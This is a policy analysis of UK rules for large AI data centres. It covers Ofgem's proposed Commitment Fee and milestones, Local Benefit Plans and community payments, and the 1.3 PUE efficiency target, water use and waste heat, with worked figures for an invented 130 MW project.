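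Even the minimum of the proposed range is several times higher than the charges Ofgem cites from abroad, which are €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and $70,000 in Georgia. Ofgem treats these as imperfect comparisons because the rules differ. It understands that Spain's charge has had little effect on the queue there, which supports a higher fee but not any particular figure. Ofgem says it cannot measure the harm that speculative projects do and that the final figure will be a matter of judgement.

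#### Weak points in the design

Industry broadly accepts the idea of a fee, but few respondents to an earlier consultation supported the fixed deposit that Ofgem has chosen. Of the 120 responses, 76 supported a fee in principle and 18 supported the fixed deposit, while 31 supported a version that returns the money in stages and 36 preferred one that grows over time. Ofgem chose the fixed deposit mainly because it is simple and deters speculators at the start.

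Its main weakness is that a developer who has put up £30.9 million would lose it by quitting, and so may keep a failing project going in the hope that it recovers. Ofgem gave the growing deposit a better score on this point because each increase would force developers to reconsider whether to continue.

Developers could also try to avoid the fee by staying under the 40 MW threshold. In theory, a developer could split the hypothetical project into four requests of 32.5 MW and pay nothing. Ofgem recognises this risk and says it will watch for a cluster of applications just below the threshold.

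Mondaq's legal briefing *Pay To Stay* (2026) says the proposals do not currently appear to cover sites that connect through a private network or an independent network operator, which would give those sites a large advantage. Developers with such an arrangement should check the final rules before assuming they are exempt.

### Milestones for projects of 10 MW or more

A deposit alone would not stop a wealthy speculator, so Ofgem also proposes new checks on whether a project is making progress. Its preferred threshold for these checks is 10 MW of rated IT load, which would cover many projects too small for the fee. That threshold refers to computing equipment, while the fee depends on the size of the grid connection.

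A developer would first say whether it plans to run the data centre itself or to lease or sell it. It could change its mind once. It would then have to pass three new milestones, on top of the existing ones:

1. **Early on, show who will use the computing.** A developer planning to lease could provide a non-binding document, such as a memorandum of understanding with a possible tenant. One planning to run the site itself would show evidence of that intention.
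2. **Later, order the main electrical equipment.** Transformers and switchgear can take a long time to arrive, so a serious developer has to order them well before construction. A signed contract or an invoice would count.
3. **Before committing to build, prove that the project is ready.** The developer would need an investment-grade credit rating or legally committed financial support, and an independent certificate for the building's design. A developer planning to lease or sell would also need a binding customer contract.

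Ofgem favours requiring that contract to cover at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least one year. For the invented project, this would mean a customer for about 20 MW of its equipment. That is a small commitment for a building that should last for decades, but a higher minimum could be difficult for companies that rent space to many small customers.

A project that misses a milestone could lose its place in the queue and the whole Commitment Fee. This could hurt a developer that is trying to build. If it lost its main tenant while waiting for power, as Nscale did at Loughton, it would have to find another customer before the third milestone, but few customers will sign up without a firm date for power. Several companies raised this circular problem with Ofgem, which responded by asking only for non-binding evidence at first.

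### Whether Ofgem has decided

Ofgem does not appear to have decided yet. Its consultation closed on 16 September 2026, and it said it would decide "later in 2026". On 21 November, The Legal 500 still described both the fee and the milestones as proposals. The government says in the Covenant that it will support their implementation, so some version seems likely, but the percentage, the thresholds and the grace periods could all change. Until Ofgem decides, a developer with a project like the invented example should check that it could raise £92.6 million rather than plan only for the lower figure.

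### Why paying the fee is not enough

If Ofgem adopts the fee and the milestones, they will provide good evidence for the second part of test one. A developer who has risked tens of millions of pounds, signed a customer and ordered transformers has made a credible commitment to use the capacity.

The financial security that a data centre provides before connecting shows very little about whether the site covers its costs. Two 130 MW data centres would provide the same amount even if one could use a spare substation and the other needed a new power line. Both would get the money back on connecting, so it would not protect other customers if one of them then closed after five years or used only half its capacity.

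The older system of connection securities is closer to what the test requires, because it is meant to stop other customers paying for works when a project withdraws. But these securities may soon become much smaller. A proposed rule change, CMP417, would apply the method used for power stations to data centres. In Ofgem's sample of 19 data centre projects, securities under the new method would average about 0.2% of building costs when the developer accepts an offer or shortly afterwards. Under the present method, the median was 7.9% and the average 11.2%.

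For the invented project, which would cost about £1.24 billion to build at Ofgem's average, the change could be dramatic:

| | Connection security | Commitment Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules, at the sample's median | £98m | None | £98m |
| Proposed rules, low fee | £2.5m | £30.9m | £33m |
| Proposed rules, high fee | £2.5m | £92.6m | £95m |

So a typical developer might have to put up less in total than it does now. This seems to conflict with Ofgem's statement that holding a place in the queue is cheap, and with the prediction in Mondaq that the proposals will become "an outright cull". The very wide range behind the averages may explain this. Present securities in the sample ranged from 0.9% to 46% of building costs, so a project with a cheap connection would face a large increase, while one with an expensive connection could see a large cut. The sample is also small, at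 nineteen projects. Ofgem has not yet approved CMP417, although the industry panel that considered it in July unanimously recommended approval.

### What evidence would show that a site pays its way

Since the government has not said what evidence it will accept, a developer would do best to work through the four costs one at a time. A convincing case would include:

- **A list of the works the project triggers.** The network company should say what each item costs and how much of it the developer will pay. This should cover reinforcement away from the site as well as the connection itself.
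- **A comparison of yearly payments and yearly costs.** The developer's network charges, minus any Growth Zone discount, should at least equal the yearly cost of the shared works that the project makes necessary. This is the break-even calculation with real numbers.
- **An independent estimate of the effect on wholesale prices and constraint costs.** One site will have a small effect, so it would make more sense for NESO or the government to model this for a whole region and give each project its share.
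- **A promise that lasts after the connection goes live.** A contract to pay for a minimum amount of network capacity for, say, fifteen years would protect other customers if the data centre closed early or used less power than planned.
- **A firm offer of flexibility, if the developer relies on it.** It should state how many megawatts the site will give up, for how many hours and at whose request. A general willingness to be flexible would not let the network company build any less.

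Few developers could compile all of this alone, because the network companies and NESO hold most of the figures. The draft NPS might give them a reason to share the work. The Legal 500 reports that the draft would make effects on electricity prices and credible grid commitments part of the assessment of larger projects in England. Officials would then need an agreed way to measure the price effects, which they could also use for test one.

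## Test two: agreeing a Local Benefit Plan

Under test two, HM Treasury asks strategic data centres to agree a Local Benefit Plan that commits them to "substantial investment" in proportion to the development's size. They are asked to develop the plan with the local community, and residents should have a "meaningful say" in how the benefits are designed and allocated. The test is meant to benefit the people who live near the buildings, noise and lorries, since any saving on electricity bills would be spread thinly across the country.

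The Treasury does not specify an amount, who has to sign, or what happens if the community refuses to take part. At a place like Auchtertool, many residents would rather have no data centre than one with generous local benefits, and on a literal reading they could make a developer fail the test by refusing to negotiate. The government will more likely accept proof that the developer tried to reach an agreement, which would make the test little more than a requirement to consult.

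### What developers already pay

The Treasury wants strategic data centres to go beyond the two local charges that developers in England and Wales already face. A Section 106 agreement is a binding contract with the local planning authority that deals with the effects of one development. For example, the developer might pay to rebuild a junction that construction traffic will block. The Community Infrastructure Levy (CIL) is a charge on new floor space that councils can choose to impose. Scotland has its own planning obligations but no levy.

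| | Section 106 | CIL | Local Benefit Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deal with the effects of one development | Fund infrastructure across the council's area | Reward the host community |
| What decides the amount | Negotiation over those effects | The council's published rate and the floor space | Unknown, beyond a link to size |
| Effect on a later owner | Binds whoever owns the land | Little, as the developer normally pays around the start of building | Depends on the contract |

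In practice, a Local Benefit Plan can be hard to tell apart from a Section 106 agreement. In Southall, west London, the developer GTR has agreed to put £750,000 into a plan for the local economy and tens of millions of pounds into training, education and infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre developers tout benefits to local communities, but do they deliver?* reports that all of this is part of a Section 106 agreement, though it resembles a Local Benefit Plan. Even a large package can fail to help the people who lose most. A freight company that had to leave the site now has smaller premises without a warehouse.

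Whoever checks test two should therefore ask whether the developer would have had to pay for each item anyway. This is harder to judge because the Treasury's examples of how to spend the new money include transport, which Section 106 and CIL often fund already.

### How much counts as "substantial"

The nearest official figures are for renewable energy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that developers look at what the government expects wind and solar farms to pay their neighbours, which is £5,000 per megawatt a year for onshore wind and £700 for ground-mounted solar. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero restated these rates on 2 December in *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026). At these rates, a 50 MW wind farm would pay £250,000 a year and a solar farm of the same size would pay £35,000.

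Other rates are possible. The Scottish Government's *Communities benefit from renewable energy* would raise the recommended wind payment to £6,000 per megawatt. The UK government's 2025 evidence review, *Community benefits and shared ownership for low carbon energy infrastructure*, also modelled a payment of £2 per MWh generated.

The table applies all four to the invented project's 130 MW connection and compares the totals with its build cost, about £1.2 billion at Ofgem's average. The last row is based on the project drawing full power all year.

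| Rate | Each year | Over 25 years, before inflation | 25-year total as a share of build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, £700 per MW | £91,000 | £2.3m | 0.2% |
| Wind, £5,000 per MW | £650,000 | £16.3m | 1.3% |
| Proposed Scottish wind rate, £6,000 per MW | £780,000 | £19.5m | 1.6% |
| £2 per MWh | £2.3m | £57m | 4.6% |

£91,000 a year would hardly be "substantial" for a project of this size. Even £650,000 is about a fifth of the developer's annual cost of tying up cash for the lowest proposed Commitment Fee. The result also depends on which megawatts the government counts. If it used the 100 MW of computing equipment instead of the connection's capacity, the wind rate would give £500,000.

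There is good reason to doubt that wind or solar rates suit a data centre at all. They are paid per megawatt of generating capacity, and a wind farm produces its full output only some of the time, while a data centre can run close to its maximum day and night. The £2 rate would therefore cost a typical wind farm slightly less than £5,000 per megawatt, but the invented project three and a half times as much.

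The rates also reflect what wind and solar developers can afford. In interviews for ClimateXChange's *Renewable energy technologies and community benefits* (2025), developers said they can offer payments more easily on established technologies, such as onshore wind, than on newer ones with thinner profits. Nobody seems to have calculated what data centres can afford, but one with a long contract from a big cloud company could probably pay much more than the wind rate, while one without a tenant might struggle to pay it.

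American developers have offered far more. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* describes a $110 million offer in Frederick County that includes a $30 million elementary school and $40 million of recreational facilities. The county had not approved the project when the article was published, so the money had not been spent. The offer still suggests that a community negotiating with a large developer could seek more than £650,000 a year.

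#### When a site could pay twice

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that a data centre with its own wind or solar farm might have to pay under both schemes. If the invented project added a 50 MW wind farm next door and paid the wind rate for both, it would owe £250,000 a year for the turbines and £650,000 for the data centre, a total of £900,000.

Whether it is unfair depends on what the payments are for. People who can see the turbines may live far from the server halls, which is a reason to pay for both. But if the turbines supply 50 MW of the data centre's 130 MW, the developer could reasonably argue that the same megawatts should count only once, which would bring the total back to £650,000.

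The UK government's existing advice, *Community benefits guidance for onshore wind in England* (2025), suggests that developers should pay for both. Where a site combines technologies with separate guidance, the developer should add the amounts together, with some flexibility so that the total does not discourage combined sites. Large companies that build turbines for their own use should still pay the full rate if local people are affected. Until the Treasury settles the point, a plan should state how many megawatts it counts for each part of the site.

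### Drawing up the plan

The Treasury has not published a procedure for agreeing a plan. The wind guidance is the best available model because it covers most of the same choices, but it is voluntary and was not written for data centres.

#### Who speaks for the community

No single body represents the local community. The UK government tells wind developers to involve parish and town councils, residents, businesses, schools, health services and charities, among others. A developer can consult all of these groups, but someone has to sign the contract on the community's behalf. In the countryside, the obvious candidate is a parish council. In a town without one, the signatory might be an existing charity or a new body set up for the purpose.

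Agreeing the plan with the council that will decide the planning application is awkward, because the council would be negotiating for money with a company whose proposal it has to judge. Developers can help by having a separate liaison officer discuss benefits.

Residents will be volunteers negotiating with professionals, so they should ask early for money to pay an independent lawyer. The developer can pay the legal fees on top of the package or deduct them from it, and both sides should agree which before the bills arrive. Residents who help design a plan can still object to the data centre.

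#### Which area counts

A wind developer should consult on benefits across at least the area it consulted about the project. The size of that area matters because £650,000 a year is about £1,080 per person in a village of 600 but £6.50 per person in a district of 100,000.

The guidance for electricity bill discounts is to set an amount per household, usually about £200, and then widen a circle around the site until the money runs out. The invented project could cover 3,250 households at the wind rate or 455 at the solar rate. A circle is easy to explain but could exclude homes on the lorry route or beside a new substation, so a data centre plan may need to list those homes specifically.

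#### Cash or works

A yearly fund lets residents change what they spend the money on, while a lump sum can pay for a large project. At Tallentire in Cumbria, a 12 MW wind farm pays £60,000 a year, of which £24,000 goes to a community fund and the rest to household bill discounts, according to the UK government's resource kit for wind projects. The 24 MW Tirgwynt wind farm in Wales instead put £500,000 into a community building at the start, according to the UK government's case study. At Tallentire's rate of £5,000 per megawatt a year, that equals a little over four years of payments.

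Residents who want the money early should expect less of it, because the developer has to find the cash now and will discount future payments. Payments of £650,000 a year for 25 years add up to £16.3 million, but the equivalent lump sum would be £9.2 million at a discount rate of 5% and £6.9 million at 8%. The discount rate is therefore as important to negotiate as the headline figure.

The developer usually manages large works itself, so volunteers don't have to run a building contract. The local council still needs to take part in the discussions, in case it was already planning to fund the same park or bus route.

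#### Who holds the money

Residents with enough time and skill can set up a charity or a community interest company, which is a limited company that exists to benefit a community rather than its shareholders. Otherwise they can pay an outside body to run the fund while a local panel chooses the projects. Cumbria Community Foundation runs the Tallentire fund this way. An outside administrator might be worth paying for if the fund receives £650,000 a year, more than ten times Tallentire's entire budget.

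Whoever holds the money should publish what it has funded and how earlier projects are going. The government plans a public register of payments for renewable energy and fines for companies that pay too little. It has not announced a register or fines for Local Benefit Plans.

#### How long it lasts

Wind farms should start paying within 12 months of first generating power and continue for as long as they operate, with yearly increases for inflation. At 2% inflation, a payment of £650,000 would grow to just over £1 million by year 25.

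A data centre plan could reasonably start sooner, since construction is when neighbours face the most lorries. Its end date is harder to settle because the operator may replace the computers several times, expand the site or close it early. If the invented project closed after ten years, payments promised only while it operated would total £6.5 million before inflation, not £16.3 million. The plan should also increase payments if the site gets a bigger connection, just as wind farm operators are supposed to renegotiate when they install larger turbines.

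Some US communities ask for a letter of credit, so they can collect from a bank if the developer stops paying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends this to avoid expensive lawsuits. But there is little experience of what happens at the end of a data centre's life. Several people interviewed for the Federation's *Before Breaking Ground* did not know of any data centre that had closed or been formally decommissioned.

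#### What binds a later owner

An ordinary contract binds the company that signed it, not whoever buys the site. This matters more for data centres than for most buildings, because some developers plan to sell the project instead of running it.

For wind farms, the government expects the seller to ensure that the new owner keeps paying, and wants the agreement to say so. A data centre plan could forbid a sale unless the buyer first accepts the same obligations. It could also require a guarantee from the parent company, in case the local company has no assets. Putting the promise in a Section 106 agreement would bind later owners automatically, but this raises a legal problem.

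### Why the plan cannot buy planning permission

The problem comes from a court case about a single wind turbine in Gloucestershire. Resilient Energy Severndale wanted to build it on a farm and promised to donate 4% of turnover to a local fund each year for 25 years, according to Mondaq's *Community fund donation a material consideration or an attempt to buy permission*. Forest of Dean District Council counted the promise in the turbine's favour and approved the project in 2015, with the donation as a condition. Peter Wright, a local resident, challenged the permission in the High Court, which quashed it.

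The council and the developer appealed twice and lost both times. In *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019), the UK Supreme Court applied an older three-part test for what a council may consider. A condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the development, and not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it. The fund failed because it was unrelated to the use of the land. It was a general inducement to grant planning permission, which "cannot be bought or sold".

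The council had relied on government policy that encouraged community-led wind projects. The court said that policy cannot make an irrelevant payment relevant, though it can help to show that an otherwise relevant condition is reasonable. The same limit applies to a Treasury policy paper. Business News Wales' *MPs Call For Boost to Community Ownership of Energy Resources* reports that in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still asking for enhanced community benefits to count in planning decisions, and it asked this only for renewable projects.

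For the invented project, a council would probably have to treat different offers like this:

| What the developer offers | Can it count towards permission? |
|---|---|
| A new junction for lorries visiting the site | Yes, it deals with an effect of the development |
| A footpath to replace one that the buildings would block | Yes, for the same reason |
| Repairs to a park on the other side of town | Probably not, unless the data centre would affect it |
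| £650,000 a year for a community fund | No |

The rule protects developers as well as residents. A council cannot refuse permission because the fund is too small, or hold out for a bigger one.

A developer can still agree a plan while its application is under way. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* notes that wind developers have long made local benefit payments while telling councils to ignore them. A data centre developer should do the same, putting the plan in a separate document and leaving it out of the case for permission. Councillors should avoid citing the plan as a reason for their vote, since an objector could use the remark in court.

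Timing is more awkward because the wind guidance leaves the final details until after planning permission, while a developer seeking strategic status may need to show a finished plan earlier. The developer could sign a plan that takes effect only if the project goes ahead. The Wright ruling concerns planning permission, so it does not by itself prevent ministers from considering the plan when they decide who gets help with a grid connection. The same £650,000 a year could therefore help a project get a grid connection while remaining irrelevant to the council's planning decision.

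### Do payments reduce opposition?

Community benefits seem to help win over undecided people. In three large surveys covered by the UK government's evidence review, people were more willing to accept hypothetical energy infrastructure near their homes when researchers told them the community would benefit. Knauf's 2022 study of German wind projects found that payments could persuade people with weak preferences and did not put off supporters, but might do little to move opponents. Research on power lines found the strongest effect among people who had already accepted the project.

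A Local Benefit Plan probably would not satisfy most people who have signed petitions against data centres, but it might change how many of their neighbours join them.

Even this could be optimistic, because the evidence comes from energy projects that most people like in principle. In a 2024 government survey, only 3% of people opposed renewable energy, while 13% said they would be unhappy to have an onshore wind farm in their area. Data centres may have more opponents in principle, and money for a park does not address an objection to AI. Much of the research also asked about imaginary projects, which are easier to accept than real ones nearby.

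John Booth, who runs the consultancy Carbon3IT, told Computer Weekly that people can see local benefits as a "bribe" to get a project approved. LeRoy (2026), in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, warns that developers can use community agreements to whitewash bad deals. His view carries some weight because his organisation, Good Jobs First, co-published the first manual on how to negotiate these agreements.

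How a payment is arranged may matter as much as its size. In an experiment by Walker and colleagues, support for an imaginary offshore wind farm rose when people heard that the law required the payment, perhaps because this seemed fairer than a gift from a company that wanted something. Other studies in the review found that payments work better when they fit local needs and residents help to shape them. On this evidence, the Treasury is right to want residents to have a meaningful say, but a published rate that every strategic data centre had to pay would look less like a bribe than a privately negotiated sum would.

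### Business rates in AI Growth Zones

Some councils will also receive money separately from any Local Benefit Plan. Business rates are a tax on commercial property, and councils normally keep only part of any growth in them. From April 2027, councils in England will keep all of the growth in business rates from AI Growth Zones for 25 years, subject to any existing arrangements, according to Mondaq's *AI growth zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*. This commitment does not cover zones in Scotland and Wales.

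The government thinks the retained tax could add £5 million to £10 million a year to local authority budgets, according to O'Malley's *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?* A 500 MW data centre paying the wind rate would contribute £2.5 million, so the retained tax could easily be worth more to an area than the plan. A developer should not count it towards test two, though, because the developer would owe the tax wherever it built, and central government gives up the money.

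The tax also may not reach the people next door, because a council can spend it anywhere in its area, such as on social care or potholes twenty miles away. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points to mixed evidence on whether residents gained from earlier enterprise zones, which also offered tax advantages to attract business. A parish council near a Growth Zone could ask its larger council to reserve a fixed share of the extra rates for the places closest to the site, ideally before the first payment goes into the general budget.

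## Test three: efficiency, water, waste heat and annual reports

Test three contains the Covenant's only numerical pass mark. HM Treasury wants developers to design new data centres for a Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better. It also wants data centres to protect nature, limit their use of public water supplies, pass on waste heat and publish annual reports, but it gives no figures for these. The part on nature adds nothing measurable to the environmental assessment that developers already face.

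### What a PUE of 1.3 means

PUE shows how much energy a site uses on top of its computing, mainly for cooling:

**PUE = the site's total energy use ÷ the energy its computing equipment uses**

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The invented project needs 130 MW to run 100 MW of computing equipment, so its PUE is 130 ÷ 100 = 1.3, which only just passes. The table shows what other scores would mean for the same equipment running at full power all year.

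| PUE | Total power | Electricity a year | Of which overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 115 MW | 1,007,400 MWh | 131,400 MWh |
| 1.2 | 120 MW | 1,051,200 MWh | 175,200 MWh |
| 1.3 | 130 MW | 1,138,800 MWh | 262,800 MWh |
| 1.5 | 150 MW | 1,314,000 MWh | 438,000 MWh |

At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5, the project would use 175,200 MWh a year more than at 1.3, about as much as 58,000 households using 3 MWh each. At 1.15, it would use 131,400 MWh a year less than at 1.3. The developer could then ask for a 115 MW connection, which would cut the proposed Commitment Fee by between £3.6 million and £10.7 million.

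Dividing the connection's capacity by the rated IT load gives only a rough PUE, because PUE normally covers energy use over a whole year. The grid connection must supply enough power for the hottest afternoon, when cooling needs the most. If the invented project's overhead peaks at 30 MW in summer but averages 20 MW over the year, its annual PUE is 1.2. A councillor who knows only the connection size and the rated IT load should therefore also ask for the annual figure.

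### How demanding the standard is

Compared with the average data centre, 1.3 is good. Adam Clark's House of Commons Library briefing on data centres (August 2025 edition) cites the Uptime Institute, an industry think tank, which put the global average at 1.56 in 2023 and found it had barely moved since 2020. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the 2024 global average lower, at 1.41, and the European average at 1.45. The European figure is probably the best guide to a typical UK site. At 1.45, the invented project would need 145 MW.

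But those averages include many old and small facilities, some of them extremely wasteful. A 2018 European Commission report found an average of 5.0 for data centres that public bodies ran on their own premises. Large new sites are far more efficient. Google claims an average of 1.09 across its data centres worldwide, and the Competition and Markets Authority found that the major cloud companies all beat the industry average in the UK, though it kept their exact scores confidential.

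There is less evidence on new AI sites, but most of the planned ones are large, and the IEA estimates that cooling takes only 7% of a hyperscale site's energy. A PUE of 1.3 allows 23% for cooling and other overhead. The UK's mild weather also reduces the need for cooling. The IEA expects the global average PUE to fall to 1.29 by 2030, so a data centre that opened that year with a PUE of exactly 1.3 would be slightly worse than average.

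Germany is stricter. Its Energy Efficiency Act sets a limit of 1.2 for data centres that open on or after 1 July 2026, which they must achieve in operation, as an annual average. Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* (2026) describes a bill, adopted by the cabinet in June, that would keep this limit but give new sites four years after opening to reach it, instead of two. The bill would also relax the targets for older sites to 1.6 from July 2027 and 1.4 from July 2030, up from 1.5 and 1.3 in the present law.

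The bill is not yet law, but it had its first reading on 24 September, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). *Energiepolitik vor dem Jahreswechsel* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports that parliament could pass it between 7 and 18 December and that how to calculate PUE is one of the points at issue.

The Treasury's target of 1.3 for new British data centres is therefore the same as the one German law currently requires old data centres to meet by 2030. A large developer can meet it easily, but it may be harder for a smaller company that rents space to many customers and needs to keep a lot of backup equipment running.

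For 6 GW of computing equipment, the gap between the two countries' standards (a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2) means another 600 MW of overhead, as much power as the whole data centre planned at Auchtertool would use. In the November 2026 edition of the briefing, Clark notes that data centres already use around 2.5% of the UK's electricity and that their consumption could rise fourfold by 2030.

### What PUE leaves out

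A data centre can improve its PUE without becoming less wasteful, or become less wasteful without improving its PUE. Suppose the invented project replaces its chips with new ones that do the same work for half the power, so its computing equipment now draws 50 MW. The overhead falls only to 20 MW, because some pumps, fans and electrical equipment have to run anyway. Total demand drops from 130 MW to 70 MW, but the PUE rises to 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 and the site misses the standard.

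A half-empty building could have the same score. If the project opened with 50 MW of computers and 20 MW of overhead, its PUE would also be 1.4, even though it might reach 1.3 once customers had filled it. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computers are doing anything useful, since idle servers count as computing equipment too.

PUE also doesn't measure carbon emissions, so a megawatt-hour from a wind farm counts the same as one from a gas turbine, including a temporary turbine on the site. It doesn't measure water use either, which matters because evaporating water is one of the cheapest ways to get a good score.

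The Treasury's standard applies to a data centre's design, so a developer could meet it with an engineer's calculation and then run the site at a PUE of 1.4 for years. An early draft of Germany's bill would also have judged new data centres on their design PUE. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, wanted the measured figure restored, and the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, criticised the draft's data centre changes as a clear step backwards. The cabinet's version returned to measured averages.

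The industry has a fair objection to that. As Gleiss Lutz points out, an operator often cannot control how efficient its customers' equipment is or how much they use it. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues that PUE is inadequate as the only measure because utilisation, availability requirements and the type of cooling also matter.

It makes sense to use the design PUE and the measured PUE at different times. Ministers have to rely on the design PUE when they choose which projects to help, because it is the only figure that exists then. After a site opens, the measured PUE is better evidence, as long as the operator gets a few years to fill the building. Many UK operators should find measured figures easy to supply, because 225 data centres are in a voluntary scheme that cuts their Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy, in return for targets to lower their PUE.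 Under the Covenant, strategic sites are asked to report their efficiency every year, but there is no set consequence for a bad result.

### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. A cooling system has to collect the heat inside the building and then get rid of it outside. In a typical water-based system:

1. Cool water flows through pipes to the computers. In the newest designs, it runs through metal plates on top of the chips.
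2. The water absorbs heat and carries it to equipment outside or on the roof.
3. That equipment releases the heat into the outside air.
4. The cooled water flows back to the computers.

This is a closed loop, so the same water keeps circulating and needs little topping up. How much water the site consumes depends mainly on step three. With dry cooling, fans blow outside air across the pipes, and on hot days a chiller (a very large refrigerator) provides the rest of the cooling. With evaporative cooling, the loop passes its heat to a second supply of water, some of which evaporates. Each litre that evaporates carries away roughly 0.7 kWh of heat, and the operator has to replace that water.

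The Treasury gives "closed loop water systems" as an example of how to reduce demand for public water. But a data centre with a closed loop inside can still evaporate large amounts of water outside to remove heat. When a developer promises to recirculate its water, as the one at Caernarfon has, residents should ask how the heat leaves the site.

Microsoft has published how much water its data centres use with different evaporative systems, and Clark's 2025 briefing gives the ranges. The table applies them to the invented project, assuming its 100 MW of computing equipment runs at full power all year. The last column uses average household consumption of 50,000 litres per person a year.

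| System | Litres per kWh | Litres a year | Same as the household use of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chillers | 2.3 to 2.8 | 2.0 to 2.5 billion | 40,000 to 49,000 people |
| Indirect evaporative: evaporation cools water, which cools the air | 0.8 to 2.1 | 0.7 to 1.8 billion | 14,000 to 37,000 people |
| Direct evaporative: outside air passes over a wet surface | 0.02 to 0.7 | 18 to 613 million | 350 to 12,000 people |

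#### Why saving water can use more electricity

Evaporation removes heat that fans and chillers would otherwise use electricity to remove. Dry cooling alone cannot cool the water below the outside air temperature, so on hot days chillers have to cool it further.

Suppose the invented project's overhead averages 30 MW with dry cooling and 20 MW with water-cooled chillers. Each year, dry cooling would save at least 2 billion litres of water but use an extra 87,600 MWh of electricity, giving a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2. The water-cooled design would therefore score better on PUE, the only measure for which the Treasury has set a number, and a developer struggling to reach 1.3 could do so by evaporating more water.

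The better design depends on the location. Almost all of southern England, where most UK data centres are, was under serious water stress in the Environment Agency's 2021 assessment, so dry cooling is probably worth the extra power there. Where water is plentiful and the grid has no spare capacity, some evaporative cooling on the hottest days might be reasonable.

Running servers warmer reduces the conflict between energy efficiency and water use. According to techUK, keeping servers at 26°C takes twice as much water as keeping them at 35°C. Cooling the chips directly also lets the system run hotter, so outside air can provide the cooling on more days of the year. But the manufacturer and the customer, rather than the data centre's owner, largely decide what temperature is safe.

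#### How much water UK data centres use

There were no official figures for water use in August 2025, because data centres did not have to report it. The best evidence was a survey of sites in England by techUK and the Environment Agency. It found that 51% used waterless cooling, 5% used water-based cooling and 44% used a mixture. About a third of sites used less than 1 million litres of water a year, which is no more than 20 people use at home, while 4% used over 100 million.

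The survey suggests that most sites use little water, but it was voluntary and anonymous, so heavy users may not have responded. It also did not record how large or old the sites were. It cannot show how much water a new 100 MW AI data centre would use.

Water companies' figures look less reassuring. In response to information requests from the Times and the campaign group Foxglove, the companies reported supplying almost 10 billion litres a year to data centres in England and Wales. Nearly all of it came from Thames Water, which supplied 140 sites. The true total is almost certainly higher, since some companies did not reply and others could not identify all their data centre customers.

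Ten billion litres is only about 0.2% of the water that England uses, but with water-cooled chillers, the invented project alone would use about a fifth of those ten billion litres. It would use 5.5 to 6.7 million litres a day, which is within Thames Water's planning range of 4 to 19 million for a large water-cooled data centre.

The annual total can also hide the days when water use is highest. Thames Water is mainly concerned that data centres need the most water in hot weather, when its network is already under strain. It has encouraged operators to store water on site and to fit devices that stop them drawing more than they agreed. A developer could offer both, along with a maximum daily figure for water use.

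Data centres can also reduce demand for the public supply by using non-drinking water. Anglian Water has suggested building them near water recycling plants and cooling them with treated sewage. techUK replies that suppliers often offer only drinking water. The Treasury asks developers to minimise demand for "public water supplies", which would seem to reward the use of recycled water, but a site that used it would still need a pipe from the treatment works.

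### Waste heat

The invented project would produce around 100 MW of heat from its computers alone. Equinix, a data centre operator, estimates that a 20 MW site could heat 4,500 homes. On that basis, the project could heat 22,500.

Waste heat from data centres is difficult to reuse because its temperature is low. Air leaves a typical server at roughly 30 to 40°C, and water from directly cooled chips can be somewhat hotter. That is warm enough for a swimming pool or greenhouse, but many older heating systems need water at 70°C or more.

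A heat pump can close the temperature gap by using electricity to move heat from something lukewarm into something hotter. If it delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity, 10 MW of electricity and 30 MW of waste heat would give 40 MW of useful heat. The smaller the rise in temperature, the less electricity the pump needs, so modern buildings with low-temperature heating are much easier to serve.

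Somebody has to pay for that 10 MW, and it could affect the PUE. If the heat pump were on the data centre's side of the meter, a simple reading of the formula would count its electricity and give a PUE of 140 ÷ 100 = 1.4. The project would fail the efficiency standard because it reused its heat. The Treasury could avoid this by excluding such heat pumps from the calculation. Until it does, developers should report the heat pumps' electricity use separately.

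The waste heat can reach people through a heat network, a set of insulated pipes that carries hot water from a central source to many buildings, so that each one does not need its own boiler. The UK's first heat network to run on data centre heat is under development in the Old Oak and Park Royal area of west London, and should supply more than 9,000 new homes and businesses. At Equinix's ratio, 9,000 homes would need the heat from about 40 MW of capacity. The location makes the network unusually easy to install, because the developers can lay the pipes while they build a dense new district.

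#### What makes a local user viable

The Treasury wants developers to design for heat reuse where there is "a viable local user", and gives homes, schools, hospitals and businesses as examples. It does not define viable. In practice, the answer depends on several things:

- **Distance.** Pipes are expensive to lay and lose some heat along the way, so a hospital across the road is a better customer than an estate five miles off.
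- **Amount.** A village of 600 people has perhaps 260 homes. At Equinix's ratio they would need little more than 1 MW, or about 1% of the invented project's heat.
- **Temperature.** A user that needs very hot water will need a larger heat pump, or more electricity to run it.
- **Price.** The heat has to cost less than the user's alternative after somebody has paid for the pipes and the heat pump.
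- **Timing.** A housing estate that needs heat in 2029 cannot wait for a data centre that gets its grid connection in 2035.

Germany has gone further in regulating energy reuse. Its current law requires data centres opening from July 2026 to reuse 10% of their energy, rising to 15% for those opening from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. A 20% quota would require the invented project to supply an average of 26 MW of heat, enough for about 5,900 homes by Equinix's estimate. The June bill would exempt a site if connecting it to an existing or planned heat network was not technically or economically viable, and any site above 1 MW would have to prove this with a cost-benefit analysis.

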